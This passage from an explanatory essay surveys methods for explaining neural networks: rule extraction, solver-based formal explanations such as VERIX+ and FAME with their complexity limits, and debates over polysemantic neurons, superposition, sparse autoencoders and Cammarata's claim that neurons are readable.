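| Clothes (Fashion MNIST) | 99.3% | 0.28 | 98.8% | 0.06 |
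| Car ratings | 99.9% | 0.18 | 99.7% | 0 |
| DNA promoters | 99.1% | 0.9 | 96.4% | 0.06 |
| Protein location | 96.8% | 0.145 | 96.5% | 0.06 |

For digits, a complexity of 0.7 corresponds to roughly 10²⁷ conditions when written out, and 0.06 to a little over 200, about as many as a 4-of-8 rule. The extra conditions raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. Some rules used as few as 3 of the 128 neurons, and Odense and d'Avila Garcez report that such compact rules were often more than 99 percent accurate.

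These percentages make the rules look a bit better than they are, because each rule covers only one digit or person. A rule that always answered "not a 7" would be about 90 percent accurate, and one that always answered "not this person" would be about 97.5 percent accurate on the face data, which has 40 people. The extracted rules are clearly more accurate than that. But if ten digit rules are each wrong on 1.3 percent of images, up to 13 percent of images could get a wrong answer from at least one rule.

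The autoencoder is an exception. The paper's abstract lists its softmax layer among the successes, but the results section reports that no rule of any complexity was accurate there. In a preliminary experiment, Odense built rules from weighted combinations of neurons instead of single neurons. This made the autoencoder's final layer much easier to describe, but made the other networks' final layers harder to describe. The choice of building blocks clearly matters, but the experiment doesn't show which ones to use.

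Odense and d'Avila Garcez concluded that rule extraction can explain parts of a network but may be impossible as a general-purpose method for explaining its internal logic. Their conclusion deserves a lot of weight because they advocate rule extraction, but it is tentative. They tested small image networks, used a heuristic search and gave each neuron a single threshold. Later studies of other networks with other methods, including studies of ECLAIRE and GPT-2 small, also ran into problems of size.

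### How long is a proof for one case?

d'Avila Garcez and Lamb reply that people can still read the proof for their own case, however large the whole rule base is. For a single rule, this works remarkably well. Writing out a 64-of-128 rule takes about 10³⁹ conditions, but proving that it applied to one input takes only 64 true ones. Proving that it did not apply takes 65 false ones.

In a deep network, those conditions are about hidden neurons, and each needs its own proof. Suppose that a network has nine layers of 128 neurons followed by a single output, and that every proof step relies on five conditions. Working back from the output, the layers take one step, then five, 25 and 125. A neuron needs only one proof however often later steps rely on it, so no layer takes more than 128 steps, and the whole proof takes at most 924. Without this reuse, the proof would end in 5¹⁰, or nearly ten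 million, conditions on the inputs.

The reply does avoid the exponential growth, because a proof's length is limited by the number of neurons rather than the number of possible combinations. But Dana, the applicant the bank refused, could make little use of 924 steps about numbered neurons, and a network with millions of neurons could need millions of steps.

A longer proof is also more likely to contain a mistake. If each step matches the network 99 percent of the time, and mistakes are independent, a three-layer proof with 31 steps has about a 73 percent chance of containing no mistakes. With 924 steps, the chance is about one in 11,000. A proof with a mistake might still reach the right answer, since one wrong condition doesn't always change the outcome, but it would misdescribe how the network got there. Odense did not try to chain rules through the digit networks, because the least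 accurate layer would have limited the accuracy of the whole chain.

A proof can also leave out the hidden neurons and mention only the inputs. It can then be a single rule with no more conditions than there are inputs. For Dana, the rule has two conditions, high debt and a missed payment. For XOR, the rule always lists every input, so it is correct but only restates the case. For a digit image, it could list up to 784 pixels, the whole picture. Such proofs are readable only when a few inputs determine the outcome, and finding the smallest sufficient set of inputs can take a lot of computation.

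Even short proofs are not enough for some tasks. An auditor looking for discrimination needs to know how the bank treats applicants in general, and reading thousands of individual proofs is a poor way to find out. Similarly, an engineer who wants to correct the network might delete a rule after reading Dana's proof without seeing which other decisions depended on it.

d'Avila Garcez and Lamb also suggest changing the networks. They advise against single undivided networks with millions of parameters and prefer separate modules, so that one symbol can refer to a large part of the system. One step in a proof could then stand for the work of thousands of neurons. This would help with networks that people have yet to build, but an existing network may have no such modules to name.

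## Explanations proved correct by a solver

A proof about one case can be short if it mentions only the inputs. For instance, Dana's high debt and missed payment guarantee that the loan network refuses. Since about 2018, a branch of explainable AI called formal XAI has used solvers to find such sets of inputs and prove that they guarantee the output. A solver is a program that searches for values satisfying a list of constraints, or proves that none exist.

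### The case against feature scores

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022) argue for this approach in *Delivering Trustworthy AI Through Formal XAI*. In their view, the best-known explanation methods either can give false explanations or include features the explanation does not need. They want explanations that are mathematically guaranteed to avoid both faults, especially in high-risk uses of AI.

Marques-Silva's *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) gives an example of an explanation that fits both a declined loan application and an approved one. The same can happen with the loan network. "Refused because of high debt" sounds right for Dana, but the network lends to people with high debt who have a steady job and no missed payment, so high debt can't be the whole reason.

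The criticism of SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over every order of revealing the features, goes deeper, because it applies even when SHAP's numbers are exact. Consider an invented model that sets credit limits:

| Steady job | Savings | Credit limit |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | £3,000 |
| yes | no | £3,000 |
| no | yes | £4,000 |
| no | no | £0 |

For an applicant with both a job and savings, the job alone guarantees a limit of £3,000. Savings are irrelevant to this result because they make no difference to anyone with a job and do not guarantee £3,000 to anyone without one. But if the four kinds of applicant are equally common, SHAP gives savings a higher score than the job. The average limit is £2,500. Learning about the job raises the expected limit by £500 if it comes first and lowers it by £500 if it comes second, so the job's score, the average of these two changes, is zero.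 Learning about savings raises the expected limit by £1,000 if it comes first and does not change it if it comes second, so savings score £500.

*Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) contains a three-feature example with a similar pattern. The model predicts 1/2. Once the first feature is known, the average output is 1/2, and it stays at 1/2 as the other features become known. Applying the SHAP formula to the averages in the paper still gives the first feature a score of 0, the second −1/16 and the third −1/4. Marques-Silva notes that earlier work interprets a score of 0 as no contribution.

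These examples refute that interpretation, but not SHAP's arithmetic. A score of zero can mean that a feature's effects cancel out, and the score is still useful to someone who wants to know how a feature moves the average prediction. The scores also depend on how common each kind of applicant is, whereas a job guarantees £3,000 whatever the mix of applicants.

### What an abductive explanation guarantees

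Let f be the model, x the input to explain and Ω the range of inputs that the guarantee should cover. A set S of features is sufficient if

for every x′ in Ω: if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then f(x′) = f(x)

Fixing the features in S at their present values guarantees the same output, however the other features vary within Ω. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set from which no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee. When Ω covers all eight kinds of applicant, Dana's only abductive explanation is high debt and a missed payment.

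A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that could change the output if their values were different. Dana has two, high debt and the missed payment, because the network would have approved the loan if either had been absent. Every abductive explanation shares a feature with every contrastive one. Otherwise, changing the features in the contrastive explanation could change the output while those in the abductive explanation stayed fixed, which contradicts the abductive explanation's guarantee.

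*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) adds a guarantee to contrastive explanations by stating what else has to stay the same. If Dana pays off the debt and keeps the job, Dana is guaranteed a loan, whatever the payment record.

A solver can also expose wrong reasons that a check against the data would miss. For example, a rule that high debt leads to refusal of a loan may match the network only because everyone in the data with high debt has also missed a payment. The solver can find an applicant with high debt and no missed payment whom the network would approve, which shows that high debt alone is not a sufficient reason for refusal.

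The guarantee covers only the network's outputs, so two networks that compute the same function in different ways have the same abductive explanations.

### Freeing one input at a time

The standard way to find an abductive explanation is to start with every feature fixed and try to free them one by one:

1. Choose a feature that is still fixed.
2. Ask whether the output could change if this feature varied along with those already freed.
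3. If it could not, free the feature. Otherwise keep it fixed for good.
4. Repeat until every feature has had a turn.

Take the function f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3) at the input (1,1,1), where the output is 1. The result depends on the order:

| Order | Feature to free | Features left fixed | Could the output become 0? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 first | x1 | x2, x3 | no | free x1 |
| | x2 | x3 | yes, at (0,0,1) | keep x2 |
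| | x3 | x2 | yes, at (0,1,0) | keep x3 |
| x3 first | x3 | x1, x2 | no | free x3 |
| | x2 | x1 | no | free x2 |
| | x1 | none | yes, at (0,0,0) | keep x1 |

Starting with x1 gives the explanation {x2, x3}, and starting with x3 gives {x1}. Both are correct and neither contains an unnecessary feature, but {x1} is shorter. A good order would free the least important features first. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that this is circular, because the explanation was supposed to show which features are important.

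Testing each feature separately and then freeing at once all those that cannot change the output alone would be quicker, but the features left fixed may no longer guarantee the output. Here, varying only x1 or only x2 leaves the output unchanged, but if both vary, the input can become (0,0,1), where the output is 0. A program can safely add to the explanation, all at once, every feature that can change the output alone, because each of them belongs in every explanation.

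### What the verifier does

A program called a verifier answers the question in step 2. It takes a network, a range of inputs and a property, such as "the score for 7 stays above the score for every other digit". It tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the range or to find a counterexample.

An exact verifier always gets an answer if it has enough time and memory. In a network of ReLU neurons, once we fix which neurons output zero, the rest is a weighted sum, which is easy to check. But if 50 neurons could each be zero or not, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations. Exact verifiers can rule out many at once, but they still run out of time or memory on large networks.

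Bounding methods avoid this search by calculating limits on what each neuron can output. The simplest limits are ranges, as in Thrun's validity interval analysis, but these don't capture how the neurons' outputs are related. Suppose two neurons both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next neuron outputs their difference. The result is always 0, but subtracting the ranges gives anything from −1 to 1. A more precise method, linear relaxation, places each neuron's output between two weighted sums of the inputs. Here both neurons' sums are x, so they cancel and the method finds the exact answer. Errors in the limits accumulate in deeper networks.

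A sound bounding method proves only true properties, but it may fail to prove some true ones. When that happens, the algorithm keeps a feature that it could have freed. The explanation is still correct, but longer than necessary.

### From small digit networks to a ResNet

With one query per pixel, a 28-by-28 image of a digit takes 784 queries. VERIX+, a 2024 method that uses the exact verifier Marabou, needs fewer because it tests pixels in groups. If it can't prove that a group can vary without changing the prediction, it splits the group in half and tries again.

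Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, reduce the computation each query needs by shrinking the network. Their method merges neurons that behave similarly and widens the output ranges to allow for the resulting error, so anything it proves about the smaller network is also true of the original. If the proof fails, the method checks whether the counterexample also works on the original network. If it doesn't, the method splits some merged neurons and tries again.

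In their worked example, a small network prefers class 2 for the input (0,1,1), and every input can vary between 0 and 1.

| Inputs kept fixed | Network | Class 1 score | Class 2 score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| second and third | original | 15–22 | 46–55 | proved |
| second and third | three neurons merged | 12–28 | 31–59 | proved |
| third only | three neurons merged | 4–28 | 17–59 | undecided |
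| third only | two neurons merged | 8–22 | 37–55 | proved |

Bassan and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The average time per explanation fell from 208 to 122 seconds for digits, from 31 to 20 minutes for objects, and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs. When they stopped both methods after 100 seconds on digits, the explanations averaged 204 pixels with merging and 409 without it.

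They also tested Anchors and SIS, two methods that look for sufficient features by sampling, without proof. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but its explanations were sufficient for only 25 percent of digits, 17 percent of traffic signs and 3 percent of objects. The figures for SIS were 22, 6 and 0 percent. This is a strict test for methods designed to find features that are nearly always sufficient, since a single counterexample counts as failure. But the results show that their explanations can't be relied on where a proof is needed.

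FAME frees many pixels at once without the error of testing them separately. For each rival answer, it uses linear relaxation to compute the lead that the network's answer provably has and the most that changing each pixel could reduce that lead. A batch is safe to free if, for every rival, these reductions add up to no more than the lead.

Suppose the budgets against two rivals are 10 and 20. Pixel P uses 2 of the first budget and 8 of the second, Q uses 7 and 4, and R uses 3 and 3. FAME ranks the pixels by the largest share each uses of either budget and starts with the smallest, which is R at 30 percent, followed by P at 40 percent. Together they use 5 and 11. Adding Q would raise the first total to 12, which exceeds the budget of 10, so Q stays fixed for now.

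The limits are loose if every pixel can vary, so FAME first calculates them assuming that at most a set number of pixels change, and frees no more than that number. It then recalculates the limits with those pixels free, which often lets it free more. An optional final step uses VERIX+ to remove any pixels that FAME kept unnecessarily.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VERIX+ on four networks. Digit pixels could change by up to 5 percent of the brightness range, and traffic-sign pixels by up to 1 percent. The results are averages over images for which changes within these limits could alter the network's answer.

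| Network | Neurons in fully connected layers | VERIX+: pixels kept | VERIX+: seconds | FAME: pixels kept | FAME: seconds | FAME with VERIX+: pixels kept | FAME with VERIX+: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 10, 10, 10 | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 | 224 | 13.7 |
| Digits, convolutional | 20, 10 | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 | 114 | 33.8 |
| Signs, fully connected | 10, 10, 10 | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 | 333 | 9.3 |
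| Signs, convolutional | 20, 10 | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 | 322 | 138.1 |

FAME was faster than VERIX+ on all four networks and found shorter explanations on three. Its explanations for the fully connected traffic-sign network were longer, although the FAME paper claims consistent gains in both speed and length. When its limits are too loose to free a batch, FAME has to test pixels with a weaker verifier than Marabou.

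The largest network was a ResNet, in which some connections skip layers. It had five convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and was trained on CIFAR-10. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on it, while FAME finished for every image. A single round freed only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes, leaving an explanation of 548 pixels. The paper also reports that the full procedure freed an average of only 241 pixels. It does not explain why this number is lower, although the full procedure adds a step that should only free more pixels.

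### Which questions are hard

Finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete, so a single query can take exponentially long in the worst case. Freeing features one at a time needs only one query per feature, but it may miss the smallest explanation. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) and *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) bring together results on how hard different questions are.

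| Task for one output | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient set with no feature to spare | fast | one hard query per feature |
| Find the smallest sufficient set | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| Find the fewest features that could change the output | fast | NP-hard |

Here "fast" means that the time grows only polynomially with the size of the tree. Σ₂ᵖ-hard problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones. Even with an instant verifier, finding the smallest sufficient set would probably not be fast, because the number of possible sets grows exponentially.

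Explaining one output can still be much easier than describing the whole model. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) shows that a program can explain a decision tree's outputs in polynomial time without first finding the shortest equivalent set of if-then rules, a far harder problem. This supports d'Avila Garcez and Lamb's fallback of explaining single cases when the full rule base is too large.

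Artelt and colleagues prove that approximating the best explanation can be hard too. In their work, an explanation is a change to the input that brings the output close to a desired value at low cost. For networks with one hidden layer and yes-or-no inputs, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best one, unless P = NP. They question whether to demand the best explanation when it is this hard to compute, and suggest accepting one that is good enough to be useful. They acknowledge that a type of explanation can be hard to compute and still be useful in practice.

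Marques-Silva also argues, more forcefully, that methods with bad worst cases can work well in practice. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for planning problems, can take exponential time but hardly ever does, and modern logic solvers routinely handle problems that are hard in theory. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects formal explanations because of worst-case results alone. But it doesn't answer the exact methods' failure on a real ResNet, which was observed in practice.

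Researchers have also tried to make explanations shorter by weakening the guarantee. A probabilistic explanation requires the output to stay the same with at least a stated probability, such as 95 percent. This can make an explanation harder to find, because fixing another feature can lower the probability. For example, a light might be controlled by two dials with three settings each, and be on if both dials are at setting 1 or neither is. Both are now at 1, so the light is on. If both dials turn at random, the light is on in five of the nine combinations, or 56 percent. If one dial stays at 1, the light is on only a third of the time. An algorithm that requires 50 percent and frees one dial at a time stops with both fixed, although freeing both would meet the requirement. For probabilistic explanations of single outputs, even finding a set of features that contains no smaller qualifying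 set is NP-hard for decision trees.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* proves that this problem does not arise for global explanations, which average this probability over many inputs. Fixing another feature never lowers the average, so freeing features one at a time works. If the inputs come from a fixed dataset, the method runs in polynomial time for any model whose outputs are quick to compute, including neural networks. However, the guarantee then covers only average behaviour on that dataset, so, like a high fidelity score, it can miss rare cases. A global explanation guaranteed to hold without exception must include every feature that ever makes a difference, which may be all of them.

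In *EXPLAINER*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) designed a language for asking many kinds of questions about a model, such as which features are sufficient and which are necessary. For decision trees and some logic circuits, each question in the language takes a fixed number of calls to a solver, however large the model is. This result requires a quick way to check whether a partly specified input guarantees an output, which ReLU networks lack in general, so it is a reason to extract a tree from a network and ask the questions about the tree. But as Boumazouza and colleagues warn, a guarantee proved for a surrogate need not hold for the original model.

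### What the guarantee leaves out

The image guarantees cover only a small region around one input. An explanation of a picture of a 7 might guarantee that the network still answers 7 if 225 pixels stay exactly as they are and each of the other 559 changes by at most 5 percent of the brightness range. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes or other pictures of a 7. Shrinking the region can also shorten the explanation. If the region is small enough, the output can't change anywhere in it, and the shortest correct explanation is the empty set because no pixels need to be fixed. An explanation may therefore be short only because the region is small.

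Bassan, Elboher and colleagues argue that letting freed features vary only within a small region is more feasible than letting them take any value. For small networks, Ignatiev and colleagues were able to let freed features take any value in their range, and explained 3,755 predictions on 21 tabular datasets. Their networks had two hidden layers, of 16 and 8 neurons, and at most 1,121 parameters. Finding a contrastive explanation and the conditions that guarantee its result took 0.31 seconds on average and at most 28 seconds.

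The abductive explanations were long, however, averaging 19.7 features on datasets that averaged 27. The contrastive explanations were much shorter, changing about two features on average, but guaranteeing the new output meant keeping about 21 others fixed. These numbers may be high partly because the features' full ranges include implausible combinations of values. Some researchers exclude these combinations with extra constraints, but the guarantee then depends on those constraints being right.

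Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* that existing methods tend to analyse the mistake that takes the smallest change to the input, even if it is not the most dangerous one. In their example, a network that recognises a stop sign is closest to mistaking it for "no passing", but mistaking it for "60 km/h" would be more dangerous. Their method, ViTaX, lets the user choose which mistake to analyse. It ranks the pixels by their influence on that mistake and finds how many of the top-ranked ones can vary while "stop" provably scores higher than "60 km/h". This is useful if the user knows which mistake is dangerous, but the guarantee does not rule out a change to a third answer.

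Scale is the most obvious limitation. The ResNet has a little over 100,000 weights, roughly a thousandth as many as GPT-2 small. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues reply that verifiers are improving rapidly and that their method will benefit from every improvement. Boumazouza and colleagues say that nothing in theory prevents FAME from handling ResNets, and that tighter limits would shorten its explanations. Both replies are reasonable, but faster computers alone will not be enough. Boumazouza and colleagues acknowledge that FAME's limits get looser as networks get deeper, and a proof that frees only 5 of 1,024 pixels explains very little.

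Even with perfect limits, the explanation would still be a list of pixels. Boumazouza and colleagues argue that, because the verifier guarantees fidelity, explanations can be compared only by size, and smaller is strictly better. Ignatiev and colleagues similarly treat interpretability as a matter of brevity. Short explanations work well for loan decisions, where each feature already has a meaning and two of them can explain a refusal, but less well for images of digits. Even 114 pixels don't show whether the network relied on the horizontal stroke of the 7 or on the empty space below it. To give a reason in those terms, a solver would need a definition of "stroke" that matches something the network uses.

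## Whether a network's neurons stand for anything a symbol could name

Every condition in a rule has to refer to something, but a network that recognises the digit 7 may contain nothing that corresponds to a stroke. In a distributed representation, each neuron helps represent many concepts. If trained networks store knowledge this way, a rule about a single neuron may not refer to anything a person could name.

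The objection that hidden neurons may not stand for anything a symbol could name applies to decompositional methods such as DeepRED, which start from rules about those neurons. It also applies to d'Avila Garcez and Lamb's comparison with decompiling, since there might be no names to recover. Pedagogical methods such as TREPAN avoid the problem because they don't analyze hidden neurons.

### A tree in place of hidden neurons

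Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, took the objection seriously enough to stop trying to explain hidden neurons. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) point out that people can see what activates a neuron in the first hidden layer and how a neuron in the last affects the answer, but both are much harder to understand for the layers in between. A neuron's effect also depends on the activity of the other neurons in its layer. The network may also rely on very many weak statistical regularities, and nothing in it separates the real ones from accidents of the training sample.

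Frosst and Hinton instead trained a decision tree to imitate the network. An ordinary tree asks yes-or-no questions. In their soft decision tree, each branching point calculates a probability of going right:

p = σ(β(w · x + b))

Here x is the image, w is a filter with one weight per pixel, and b is a constant. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and a larger β makes the decision sharper. One filter in their digit tree separates 3s from 8s by detecting ink in the two gaps that, if filled, would turn a 3 into an 8. If each gap has a weight of 4, b is −4 and β is 1, then an 8 with ink in both gaps scores 4, which gives a probability of 0.98. A 3 with both gaps empty scores −4, which gives 0.02, and a digit with one gap filled scores 0, which gives 0.5.

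Each endpoint of the tree has a fixed probability for every digit. The tree classifies an image using the endpoint that the image is most likely to reach, so the explanation is the list of filters along the path to that endpoint. Averaging over all the endpoints was slightly more accurate, but the explanation would then have to include every filter in the tree.

Frosst and Hinton trained the tree on a mixture of the true labels and the network's probabilities, and compared it with the same kind of tree trained on the data alone.

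| Task | Network accuracy | Tree trained on the data | Tree trained with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 99.21% | 94.45% | 96.76% |
| Letters | 95.9% (several networks combined) | 78.0% | 81.0% |
| Connect 4 outcomes | not given | 78.63% | 80.60% |

The network's help closed about half the gap on digits, but the tree still made four times as many errors as the network. On letters, the tree lost about 15 percentage points.

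The tree is also less readable than it sounds. In a tree with eight levels, a digit passes through eight filters of 784 weights each, or 6,272 weights in total. People can view these filters as pictures, and the first Connect 4 filter was informative because it separated games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre. But the letter data consist of numerical measurements, so a filter for them is only a list of weights.

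Frosst and Hinton say the tree "works in a completely different way" from the network, and they propose using the tree to make the decisions. That is reasonable when explanations matter more than the lost accuracy, but it doesn't show whether anyone could name what the network's own neurons do.

### Five concepts on two neurons

The best-known evidence that neurons lack clear meanings came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation at the time, that cats and cars share no relevant property and the neuron represents two unrelated concepts. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. In a rule, the condition "this neuron is active" would then mean "there is a cat or the front of a car", and perhaps other things nobody has found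 yet.

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated this in small networks trained on artificial data. A network with room for two concepts without overlap kept only the two most important when the concepts were often present, but could store more when each was rare.

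Two neurons, A and B, can hold five concepts as equally spaced points around a circle, in the order cat, car, bread, snow and guitar. The network represents a concept by setting A and B to the two coordinates of its point. To check for a concept, it multiplies each neuron's value by the matching coordinate of that concept's point, adds the two results and subtracts 0.31. If the total is negative, the network replaces it with zero.

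| Concept checked | Cat alone: sum | Cat alone: final reading | Cat and bread: sum | Cat and bread: final reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Car | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Bread | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Snow | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Guitar | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

A cat alone is read correctly, but a cat and bread together are read as "car". If cats and bread rarely appear together, storing three extra concepts may be worth the occasional error. But neuron A is now polysemantic. If the point for cat lies on A's axis, A is positive for cat, car and guitar.

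Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Suppose a network represents a cat by making neurons A and B both positive, and a car by making A positive and B negative. Both neurons respond to both concepts, but this isn't superposition, because two neurons are enough to represent two concepts without interference. Someone who knew the encoding could recover each concept exactly. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons are not enough to prove it.

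### Looking for better units

If concepts are combinations of neurons, researchers could try to find and name those combinations. Sparse autoencoders, which Friedman and colleagues used to write rules for GPT-2, are the main tool for this. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the effort to the results on toy networks and the growing difficulty of understanding language models.

A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activity x, a list of numbers, and produces a longer list f of feature values. A second step tries to rebuild x from f:

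f = ReLU(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂)

x̂ = W₂f + b₁

Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants to make the rebuilt activity x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of f at or near zero. In the cat example, a successful autoencoder would turn the values of A and B into five features, with only the cat feature active for a picture of a cat. Features found this way are often much easier to interpret than neurons. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still called it the field's consensus that researchers must look beyond individual neurons.

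But an autoencoder is itself a model, and it reproduces the network's activity imperfectly. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated the damage from replacing one layer's activity with the autoencoder's version. The language model's predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that this seemed true, but that converting the damage into computing power is difficult. Rules that run through several layers would need several autoencoders, which could make the damage worse.

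A feature's name can also be misleading. A feature for words beginning with S might fail to respond to "short" because a more specific feature responds to it instead. A rule using the general feature would then have an exception that the feature's name does not suggest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that these methods can produce interpretable features even when there is no superposition to undo, so finding such features does not confirm the superposition hypothesis.

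Another approach is to change the network. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes a different activation function that increased the share of neurons with a quickly recognisable meaning from 35 to 60 percent without hurting performance. The change may also have made other features harder to find.

### Cammarata's case for readable neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers were wrong to give up on neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to be spread across unrelated dog neurons so that it could be recovered later. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no second published example of such a circuit.

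According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata found that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape common to cats and cars. If so, a symbol could name what the neuron responds to, and the earlier failure to find a shared property was weak evidence that none existed.

Cammarata attributes the difficulty of interpreting InceptionV1's later layers to its architecture and to weak tools. In the original network, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata rates 99 to 100 percent of them as easy to interpret in a version with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than the combinations of unrelated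 concepts that superposition would predict.

The evidence is less settled for language models. Their neurons can output positive or negative numbers, and Cammarata counts each sign, or "pole", separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90 percent of poles had one main job, 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

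Much of this difference depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and compares it to a branch growing smaller branches. The history makes the combination understandable, and without it the neuron could look polysemantic.

Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on such choices and on how much weak activations count. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. With enough ingenuity, people can find something in common between almost any two things, so whether a label predicts what the neuron does is a better test than whether it sounds plausible.

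### Testing the labels

Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and two colleagues, all from Goodfire, ran tests of this kind in November, described in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9 percent when all but the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts were set to zero on each token. Most of a neuron's influence came from unusually strong activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

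AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and described them in English. Tigges and colleagues tested these descriptions in several ways:

- A judge model used them to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95 percent accuracy.
- A model used them to predict a neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting the predictions for the real values repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
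- A model used them to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

These results are much better evidence than a list of plausible labels. The last test is especially impressive because the description has to work on new text. The 95 percent figure is easier to overrate. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge misclassifies 5 percent of both active and inactive passages. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995. A rule that used the description as its condition would be wrong about 98 percent of the passages it picked out.

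Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with autoencoder features on a grammatical task. The language model Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice, then set every neuron below the top ranks to its average activity. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, and neurons did as well as autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had measured neurons after the layer mixed their outputs, which made the circuits about 100 times larger.

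The 200 neurons explain why the model predicts one form of a verb over another, such as "has" over "have", but not why it predicts that verb at all.

### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron can look inconsistent if researchers study only what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore examines what each neuron contributes to the model's output. One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B contributes the name "John" for inputs about both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel. The two inputs have little else in common, and an automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

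In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. Knowledge can therefore be distributed and still be readable, which weakens the inference that Frosst and Hinton drew in 2017.

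These findings do not rule out superposition elsewhere in a language model. Each layer reads from and adds to a running total called the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to overlap in this stream, where compression is needed much more, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If Linsefors is right, a neuron may have a clear role even though the signals it reads overlap.

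Readable neurons also have some practical value. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested them as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### What the critics dispute

Landymore's *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was among those who praised Cammarata's essay. *Media Monitor*, however, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Nanda complains that the essay stretches the word "readable" too far.

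Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. His figure and Cammarata's 90 percent could both be right, because they measure different things. A person could know what most neurons respond to and still have little idea how they work together. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, and says some readers have taken the claims too far.

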